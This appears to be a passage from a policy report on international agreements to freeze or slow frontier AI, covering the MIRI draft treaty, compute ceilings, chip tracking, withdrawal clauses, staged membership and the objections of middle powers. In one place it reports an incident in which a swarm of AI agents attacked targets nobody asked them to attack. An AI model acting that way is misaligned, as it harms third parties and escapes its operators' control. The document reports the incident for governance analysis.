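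Outsiders can also build on these models. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by post-training alone, and anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can try the same with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A cutoff date could still determine who may train the next large base model, but it could not undo what others gained from the last one.

AI development also has no event like a test explosion. A training run takes place inside a data centre that may also be serving customers, and the developer can keep the result to itself. Edwards and Emberson note that the leading companies hold back their best models, so the true gap is probably wider than the published one. The closest equivalent is a public release, which has a date everyone can see. But a cutoff based on release would leave out a company with a powerful unreleased model, just as the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state left out a state with an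 untested arsenal.

Independent testing could fill part of the gap. The British and American institutes were able to test Kimi K3 without relying on Moonshot's own figures because the model was available to them. They could test an unreleased model only if its developer or the developer's government gave them access.

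## Freezing frontier AI by agreement among a few states

A few states could freeze frontier AI in two ways. They could keep the right to train the most capable models and get everyone else to renounce it, as the five nuclear-weapon states did with nuclear weapons in the NPT. Or they could stop training such models too, and run the system that checks that no state resumes. Other states would then give up only what everyone gives up, but the inspectors would answer to governments those states could not outvote.

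### A treaty that stops everyone

The most complete plan for a general stop is a fifteen-article draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that fears that humans will go extinct if developers build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) before they know how to control it. The draft forbids every party to build superintelligence. It also limits training compute, because nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce superintelligence.

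No party may permit a new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, use only approved training methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body may authorise bigger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

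The ceiling is deliberately low, to leave some margin in case training methods improve before a treaty could take effect. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute as the ceiling allows.

Enforcement depends on tracking chips. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

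The draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. A non-party could still rent chips in a member's monitored data centre, although the drafters suggest ending this access if necessary. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, this makes membership the easiest way to get the goods the treaty controls.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries can add members, but each new member would also have a veto, and the drafters prefer a small council because it can act faster.

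Other parties have little say. They can recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and sit in on council meetings if invited. An amendment takes effect once the council agrees to it. A state can decline an NPT amendment and stay in the treaty, but under the MIRI draft it would have to accept the change or leave.

The council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so on the draft's wording the United States could block an inspection of an American site and China could block an inspection of a Chinese one. The drafters expect the two to check each other mainly through their own intelligence services, and the technical body must give both countries everything it learns. A country without spy satellites would have to trust that the United States and China were watching each other closely enough.

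Scher and colleagues give a precedent for each article, though they note that a precedent shows that a clause is feasible, not that it will work. Some of the parallels are loose. They model the council on the "NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, has 35 members and gives none of them a veto. Their precedent for Taiwan is closer. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by its principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might avoid China's objection to giving Taiwan its own status.

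### Joining and leaving

The draft aims for worldwide membership but has no article on accession. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a state that missed the signing would probably need the consent of every existing party to join. A real treaty would need to include one, since the plan depends on nearly every state joining.

The withdrawal clause copies the NPT's wording about "extraordinary events" but is stricter. A state must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year it must place its registered clusters and chip-making equipment under the council's control or let inspectors watch it disable them. This closes the gap that North Korea exposed when it left the NPT. The drafters say they could not readily find such terms in earlier treaties.

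A state that has left can still face what the draft calls "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state, party or not, is building superintelligence, a member may sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members agree not to retaliate. Since a treaty cannot bind a non-party, the draft justifies these actions by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Lawyers dispute how far that right allows a state to strike before anyone has attacked it.

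These terms would work best against weak states. Nobody could make the United States or China give up its chips if it left the agreement, and strikes on either country would risk nuclear war.

### What present holders would keep

The general stop bans new training but partly grandfathers existing models, which stay in use even if they were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above that level in mid-2025. Many are open-weight, and the drafters accept that people will keep using them. To prevent large improvements, the drafters limit further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP per run.

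This leaves American companies far ahead. Training Claude Mythos took an estimated 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a newcomer would need more than six years to match Mythos within the limit. But the draft also restricts the research that produces such improvements, so the newcomer might never catch up. The draft gives no government a right to models that others trained, so countries without their own would have to rent access or use open-weight models.

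The treaty would also preserve the current distribution of hardware. The council may cap the world's annual chip production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows "modest expansion". Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country could build a chip industry as a member and then withdraw. Either the United States or China could therefore stop a third country from importing the machines needed to make AI chips. The parties would also ban some research into better chips, so a latecomer could not easily overcome the shortage with better designs.

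Council members would also benefit from lighter inspection. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as intelligence agencies' data centres, and its commentary concedes that other states may find this unfair.

Still, the states that now have frontier AI would give up much more than the NPT required of the nuclear powers, because the United States and China could not train successors to their best models. The drafters list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks.

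### How much time a partial freeze would buy

A halt that leaves out some developers gives the others only as much time as the excluded developers need to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Evidence from 2026 is roughly consistent with this, as Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months.

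But a lag measures how soon a follower will reach a level someone else has already reached, not how much longer anyone would need to build something catastrophic. The drafters acknowledge that nobody knows how far superintelligence is from today's models. An American halt might also slow Chinese companies, which would no longer have new American models to learn from.

If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the drafters think the next closest developer would catch up in "a couple of years". That estimate now looks optimistic if outsiders can buy chips. A third country could start from a published Chinese model that is only months behind the frontier. If it matched the fastest pace so far, it could build a data centre in four months and complete a 10^26 training run in another three.

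Few countries could do this as quickly, because they would need skilled engineers as well as chips, and even France's Mistral trails the leading Chinese companies. The estimate of a couple of years is therefore more plausible for a state that the United States and China have cut off from chips, and cutting it off would already be a form of enforcement.

### An agreement with an end date

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. It suggests conditions for lifting the freeze, including expert agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work and a years-long track record of safety research. But lifting the freeze would require consensus in the council, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely.

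In a paper for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, Finke studied how such an agreement should loosen or end. He assumed a ceiling on training compute, with China and the members of NATO as parties and some less capable states outside. None of the eight sets of treaties he reviewed specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. Most only include provisions for states that want to leave early.

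He judged possible conditions mainly by how accurately they track the danger, and then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it may expire while the danger remains. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts disagree on how much is enough.

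Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement with an organisation to propose conditions for raising the ceiling. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the freeze by two years or let it end. Unlike the MIRI draft, which continues unless its council agrees to stop, Finke's agreement would end by default. This would make it easier for a doubtful government to sign, but a government that wanted to race would only have to wait for it to expire. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to restart.

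Members could also leave with four months' notice. Finke matched this period to the fastest data-centre construction so far. He reasoned that if a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and started building a data centre, members should be free to resume training before it overtook them.

This works only if the members notice the construction when it begins. If they discovered it two months late and gave notice that day, the outsider could begin training two months before they were free to. Finke adds that the notice period would need to change if construction became faster, and that reliable chip tracking would also affect the calculation. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

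Finke's four-month withdrawal period is meant to let a member respond quickly to a rival outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months in the MIRI draft to give the remaining members time to disarm the one that is leaving, and they would use sanctions or force against an outside rival.

### Designs that keep a privileged group

Other proposals let the leading powers keep developing AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a "Multipolar Strategy", in which the superpowers compete while denying AI chips and dangerous models to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track chips much as they track uranium, and companies would guard the weights of their best models.

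Under the plan, each superpower would deter the other from seeking complete dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. No treaty would limit what either may build. The three call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

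Like the NPT, this lets the strongest states keep what they deny to others, but it classifies states by reputation instead of by a date or a test. A state such as Brazil is neither a superpower nor a pariah, so in practice its access would depend on the governments that control chip exports, and they could reclassify it whenever they liked. The United States reclassified Poland and Portugal twice in two years.

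Hendrycks and colleagues reject a general halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty that nobody can verify would be "toothless". The MIRI draft addresses much of the second objection with inspectors and the threat of force. It has no good answer to military demand for these capabilities, except that leaders might change their minds once they understood the risk. Both plans depend on governments being willing to attack a rival's data centres.

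Such threats may not keep the peace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but the players ended up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation against proliferation became possible only when Root added shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The result supports the prediction that rivals will turn to sabotage, but gives little reason to expect a stable stand-off.

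A more extreme design would concentrate development in one project. A US congressional commission on China has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would react before the project succeeded.

The project could also be international. Finke considers one that would continue under a freeze while everyone else stayed below the ceiling. He doubts that governments would agree to it, since a successful project could become more powerful than any one of them. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored project among the conditions that might allow their freeze to end. A general freeze could therefore lead to a single privileged project, whose membership would then be disputed.

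### What any freeze needs

Under a freeze, others must be able to see when a state exceeds the limit. The NPT could set its limit at exploding a nuclear device. The MIRI draft tries to detect training by finding the chips, but this method becomes less reliable as clusters get smaller. The table gives the draft's own estimates.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Can satellites help to find it? | When the drafters expect to have registered it |
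|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest, which is more realistic. The drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a thousand clusters of 100 chips, each able to reach the ceiling in four months.

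Visibility in turn depends on controlling the inputs, which include knowledge as well as chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cluster that inspectors must be able to find shrinks by two-thirds each year. After three years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved about two years' worth of compute.

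This is why the MIRI draft restricts research, but that restriction has less precedent in earlier treaties than any other part of the plan. The NPT did not stop anyone from studying physics. The draft argues that tracking researchers is feasible because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but it also puts attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000. A breakthrough by a few people using ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

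The leading states also have to bind themselves. China is unlikely to accept a freeze that leaves it permanently second. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, warned that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities". The MIRI draft partly addresses this by giving China an equal vote and stopping American training, but China would still have weaker models on the day of the freeze. It might prefer to wait until it had caught up, and by then the United States would have less reason to want a freeze.

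Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. However, RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a model in which restraint can fail even when both rivals prefer it, because each doubts that the other will make its conduct visible. In the model, the rivals first choose how closely to oversee their own AI companies, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The first choice matters because a government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying.

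Inspection also deters cheating less as the rivals come to believe that human-level AI is near, because less time remains to punish it. A freeze agreed early would therefore be easier to maintain, but leaders may not see the need for one until late.

The United States and China are far from binding themselves. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion column, attributes their reluctance to competition among companies and among countries, which prevents any of them from slowing down.

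Finally, the cutoff date should already have passed when the negotiators announce it. The MIRI draft treats a model as old if it existed on the day the treaty took effect, which gives developers a strong reason to finish large training runs while governments negotiate and ratify. By the draft's figures, a company with 100,000 H100s could use about 2.6×10^26 FLOP in a month, 260 times the ceiling the treaty would set, and keep the resulting model. Negotiators could avoid giving developers this incentive by exempting only models that existed before the talks became public.

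States would then need proof of which models existed before the cutoff. The draft requires governments to register their chips but not their existing models, so a developer could secretly train a model after the cutoff and present it as an old one. A public release before the cutoff would prove a model's age. To protect an unreleased model, a company would have to declare it to the technical body, which would show its rivals' governments how far ahead it was.

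## Starting an AI agreement small and adding members and duties later

The MIRI draft needs nearly every state to stop at once, and its drafters concede that the political will for this does not exist. A smaller agreement might come sooner. A few states could accept light duties, then admit others and add stricter duties as trust grew. Political scientists disagree about whether treaties built this way end up stronger.

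### One limit for all, or a limit for each

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an agreement that starts with few members tends to achieve deeper cooperation than one that starts with many. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates this reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same water. Suppose that, without a treaty, the cleanest would emit 10 tonnes a year, the next 20, and so on up to 110. The members vote on one limit for all of them, and the middle member's preferred limit wins because neither the cleaner nor the dirtier states have a majority without it. The limit is 60 tonnes if all eleven states join, but 30 if only the five cleanest do.

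The small treaty sets a stricter limit but reduces pollution less at first. Without a treaty, the eleven states emit 660 tonnes. A limit of 60 for everyone reduces this to 510, if the cleaner states don't pollute more in response. A limit of 30 for five states reduces it only to 630. The small treaty also reaches 510 once three more states accept the limit of 30, and if all eleven accept it, the total falls to 300. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from the states that join later, and a state that would rather emit 80 tonnes will accept 30 only if its preferences change or membership brings it some other benefit.

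Downs and his co-authors assume that decisions take a two-thirds majority, which protects the founders for a while. With eight members, five would like a looser limit, but they need six votes. A ninth member who also wanted this would give them the sixth. The founders should therefore wait to admit the ninth state until it, or one of those five, supports the limit of 30.

Gilligan objects that most treaties don't set the same limit for every member. If a reluctant state can have its own looser limit, the others have no reason to loosen theirs when it joins. In his model of five states, four would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes a treaty that gives each state its own limit. The table compares the result with that of a treaty that leaves out the fifth state.

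| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty of four | Treaty of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| The reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

The reluctant state cuts its emissions by only a third. But that cut makes the other states better off, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts and they will still sign.

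This result depends on the assumption, which Gilligan admits is a limitation, that nothing takes effect until every invited state has agreed. Without that condition, the fifth state would do better outside, where it could keep emitting 2 units while the others cut. He also accepts that some agreements need a single policy, such as a shared currency.

Trade agreements provide some evidence for the other side. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the GATT, the 1947 tariff agreement, and its successor, the WTO, both raised trade most when they had the fewest members, and less as more countries joined. This fits the theory, though the early members may have made the easiest tariff cuts first. Both also worked by consensus, so each new member could block decisions, as could each new member of the council in the MIRI draft.

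For AI, the choice between these theories depends on how the harm arises. In Gilligan's model, every state's pollution adds to the total, so even a small cut by a reluctant state helps. But a single successful superintelligence project could cause the whole catastrophe, so a ban that gave reluctant states a looser limit would defeat its purpose. A treaty among only the most willing states wouldn't be enough either, unless they could restrain everyone outside it.

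### Three staged proposals

An agreement can have few members and still cover most of an activity. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption, according to figures Gilligan cites. An AI agreement could do this with even fewer members. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier labs, all in the United States and China, and argues that rules will become harder to agree on as commercial networks grow.

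Scher and colleagues describe a route in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. In the second stage, the two governments exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, the hardware these run on and the location of their data centres. They also notify each other before large training runs, and other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily in the same format. The two governments don't negotiate the ban on large training runs, or test ways of checking compliance, until the third stage. The full treaty follows in the fourth. The fifth stage covers research on how to build superintelligence safely, and the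 sixth covers its use.

This order lets inspectors practise before anything important depends on their work. It also leaves training unrestricted through the first three stages, and the drafters give no dates for those stages. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel covers a small part of stage two. Before that month's talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had advised the two governments not to expect a treaty. It wanted them to compare their fears of losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate the pace of AI development.

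In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps, starting with companies. He said the steps need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that this would be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

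The plan resembles the start-small theory, except that it admits countries by type of government rather than by how keen they are. The United States is in the inner circle, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. The keenest parties here are therefore companies, and Amodei says that some of the coordination they want is legally difficult without government help.

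His goal is also more modest than the MIRI draft's. He wants perhaps an extra year or two to make models safer, and says companies could have it "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes it easier for the plan to win support in Washington, but gives everyone behind the leaders less reason to join. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined American legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how far AI systems may improve themselves. It still described international coordination as something to pursue while "holding the line on export controls".

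In an earlier plan published in Lawfare, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered help with civil nuclear power alongside controls on weapons. Under the plan, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier developers, coordinate their policies towards other countries, and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with states that would otherwise get none. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes the plan as a way of using other countries' technological dependence on these allies.

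Of the three, O'Keefe's plan gives latecomers the clearest reason to join. Its nuclear model is also a warning, as India's 1974 test showed.

### Which duties can wait

A delay in limiting CFCs was tolerable because each extra tonne did only a little damage. Whether a duty in an AI agreement can be delayed likewise depends on how much damage the delay would do.

Most incident reporting can start later. If a country joins or reports late, the others miss some warnings but still get the rest. These warnings can be valuable. Amodei gives the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of two reasons he came to favour a slower pace. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and Anthropic could learn from it because others had published what happened. A country whose companies run no frontier models will have few such incidents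 to report, so little is lost by giving it two years to set up an office. Reports of an AI system escaping its developer's control should start at once, because other developers may be about to repeat the mistake and a short notice takes almost no effort.

New members can delay pre-release testing for some models. If a developer in a newly joined country publishes a model weaker than those anyone can already download, releasing it untested adds little danger. A stronger model should be tested first, since nobody can recall it once the weights are public. The delay should therefore depend on the model as well as the country. Countries also need less time if someone else can run the tests. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body could do so, and a member would not have to build its own institute first.

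Chip registration is harder to delay, because gaps in the register would let people legally keep chips hidden. A two-year delay might be tolerable for a cluster of 100 H100s but not for one of 1,000. On the MIRI draft's figures, the smaller cluster could perform about 6×10^24 FLOP in two years, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5. In practice a cluster that small would struggle to train such a large model, and the result would be two years out of date. The larger cluster could perform about 6×10^25 FLOP in the same time, close to Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. New chips need no delay, since the seller can register them at export.

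A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence cannot delay its limits on training for some countries. A country with 16,000 H100s and a two-year exemption could complete eight runs of 10^26 FLOP, each a hundred times the MIRI ceiling, and any of them might produce superintelligence. If the purpose is only to slow the leaders down, as Amodei proposes, exempting a country well behind them does little harm until it catches up. The exemption could then last until the country's best model came close to the frontier, but somebody would have to measure the gap, and if it were only a few months, there would be little time to argue about the result.

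### What suppliers can offer, and whether they can promise it

Joining late is attractive if membership imposes burdensome duties and brings no benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions on states that stay out.

Chips are the most valuable inducement and the hardest to promise. The American government can promise export licences, but it cannot guarantee Nvidia's supply or prices. It can also withdraw licences or scrap a whole licensing system, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. The promise loses value if outsiders can buy the same chips. CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, points out that the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee while demanding that its partners coordinate their export controls.

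Amodei's proposal offers China almost nothing. He wants export controls to stay, and his company, Anthropic, has urged policymakers to further restrict Chinese labs' access to advanced computing power. A plan that asks China to accept limits without offering it chips would have to rely on fear of the technology or on equally strict limits on the United States.

There is also a conflict between what makes an offer safe for the supplier and what makes it reliable for the recipient. A country that owns its chips can keep them after breaking its promises, while a country that rents computing power abroad can lose it overnight even if it has complied. Scher and colleagues mention chips with hardware locks that need several parties' approval to keep working. This would protect the suppliers, but any one supplier might then be able to shut down a member's hospitals along with its AI labs. A recipient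 would be safer if the chips kept running unless several governments, including some recipients, agreed to switch them off.

Access to models has similar weaknesses. Companies own the best models and can cut off access to them. Access to open-weight models is more reliable, but non-members have it too.

Testing help is worth less but is much easier to promise. A state that learns how to test models keeps the knowledge, and a common testing body can share its results on foreign models that the state's hospitals or banks already use. Early members also have the advantage of helping to write the tests. Suppliers could make their other promises firmer by writing them into contracts with financial penalties for breaking them. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* suggests a similar commitment for minerals, in which the US Department of Defense would guarantee purchases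 from suppliers for 20 years.

That proposal concerns Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure the supply of chips. Its experience already shows some of the difficulty of starting small. ORF America argues that the group needs a way to bring in new members. According to CEPA, the group seems to choose partners more for political alignment with Washington than for industrial strength. Canada is missing, and the EU appears to have only guest status. Governments have little reason to prepare to join if they cannot tell what would qualify them.

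### A sample clause

The following illustrative article is for an agreement that also limits training compute. It counts chips in H100-equivalents and borrows several rules from the Montreal Protocol.

1. Test. A party belongs to the delayed tier if it had less than 0.1 per cent of the world's AI computing power on the cutoff date, counting chips on its territory and chips that its government and companies rented abroad. All other parties belong to the full tier.
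2. Date. The cutoff date is the last 31 December before the negotiators announced their talks.
3. Baseline. A party's baseline is the stock of AI chips on its territory on the cutoff date, according to export and customs records.
4. Delay. Once the agreement takes effect, parties in the delayed tier have two years to begin reporting incidents, testing models before release and registering clusters of up to 100 H100-equivalents from their baseline. They must report at once any AI system that escapes its developer's control, and must test any model more capable than the best open-weight model then available. A party that joins late gets only the time that remains. No party may delay registering other chips or observing the limit on training.
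5. Graduation. A party in the delayed tier moves to the full tier when it has exceeded 0.1 per cent at two quarterly counts in a row. The move needs no vote, and each party consents to it by joining.
6. Review. The parties review the article every year. They may add duties or change its figures by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each tier, and may allow the delayed tier up to two years to meet a new duty. They may not extend a delay.

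Some critics would reject this approach entirely. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs, including computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. This is a strong objection to treating a chip count as a measure of national AI power, but a weaker one to paragraph 4, because a government can report an incident or register a cluster whatever its rivals are competing over.

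Governments that accept the approach would argue most about the test in paragraph 1. In January 2026 the threshold would have been about 15,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A country could pass it because an American company had built one large data centre there, so Malaysia, for example, might lose the delay because of chips that its own firms never use. Leaving out foreign-owned chips would be worse, because companies could then move their clusters to whichever member had the lightest duties. The threshold would also rise as the world's stock of chips grew, so a country could triple its chips over a few years and stay in the delayed tier.

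The past date in paragraph 2 prevents a rush to import chips, but it disadvantages governments that had ordered a data centre and not yet received it. The records in paragraph 3 don't cover smuggled chips, so an owner could not prove that they belonged to the baseline, and would have to register them immediately or keep them hidden. An amnesty might bring more smuggled chips into the register, but it would reward the smugglers.

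Under paragraph 4, a developer could avoid a test by making its model look weaker than it is. The exemption also widens whenever anybody publishes a better open-weight model, which may happen just when testing matters most. Poorer members would probably ask for money as well as time, since the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries both a delay and support from a Multilateral Fund.

The last sentence of paragraph 4 would draw the strongest objections. It gives the delayed tier extra time for paperwork but none for the training limit, while American and Chinese companies keep models they trained before the limit. A late joiner could reasonably ask to train up to the level of those models first, much as developing countries could increase their CFC use up to a ceiling. If the agreement is meant only to slow the leaders down, that request is hard to refuse, because the capability already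 exists elsewhere. The founders would have a good reason to refuse if the agreement is meant to stop superintelligence, because catching up takes the same chips and engineers as going further, and by then better training methods might carry the newcomer past the old level before inspectors noticed.

Paragraph 5 avoids a vote, but a state that dislikes its new tier can still withdraw. Paragraph 6 is meant to prevent repeated extensions like those the WTO gave its poorest members on patents. It would come under pressure the first time a poor country missed its deadline because the promised testers never arrived.

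## Objections from states outside an AI agreement led by the United States and China

An agreement like the one sketched above would need the consent of many governments outside the American and Chinese talks on AI. Some already distrust those talks, although the two countries had agreed on very little by late November 2026.

### What the two powers have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

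It is not clear whether the United States and China have held a formal round of AI talks. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue existed but the governments were still setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but CNA's detailed account of the meeting, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, mentions no formal round of AI talks. A China economist told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

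The Shenzhen meeting produced one result on AI, by the American account. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Other governments can hardly rely on an agreement that only one side describes in detail.

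The warning channel has no agreed trigger either. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compares the channel to "a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning.

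### The call from the middle powers

In the week of Xi's visit, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a wider appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to testing expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

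World leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI models is not binding and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). Its organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like a body similar to the IAEA, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN (InfoCom, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026)).

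Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Leaders from 31 countries attended an online meeting on 28 October, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for reporting incidents and near misses. The United States and China had still not signed. India, Japan, Britain and France were not on the first list of signatories either.

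France led a separate declaration in November, the Paris Call, which Canada, Japan and the Netherlands endorsed along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its commitment to early warnings of serious incidents is voluntary. A University of Ottawa law professor told Global News that such promises will never work without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

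The United States, China and India have each joined some AI groupings and stayed out of others. The table includes the 2025 Paris summit statement, whose 58 signatories called for wider access to AI and warned against "market concentration" (The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*).

| Arrangement | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
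| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No | No | Not at its launch |
| World AI cooperation organisation proposed by China | No | Yes | No |

None of the five includes all three countries.

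### No voice in the rules

A columnist for The Tribune writes that the middle powers want an arrangement open to everyone, while the great powers are offering one controlled by two countries. The columnist worries that a dialogue about preventing misunderstandings could grow into an effort to set rules for everybody, and therefore wants India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing define these terms themselves and present the definitions as fact. Aditya Vashistha, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues more broadly in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has "little say" in how companies build and test AI.

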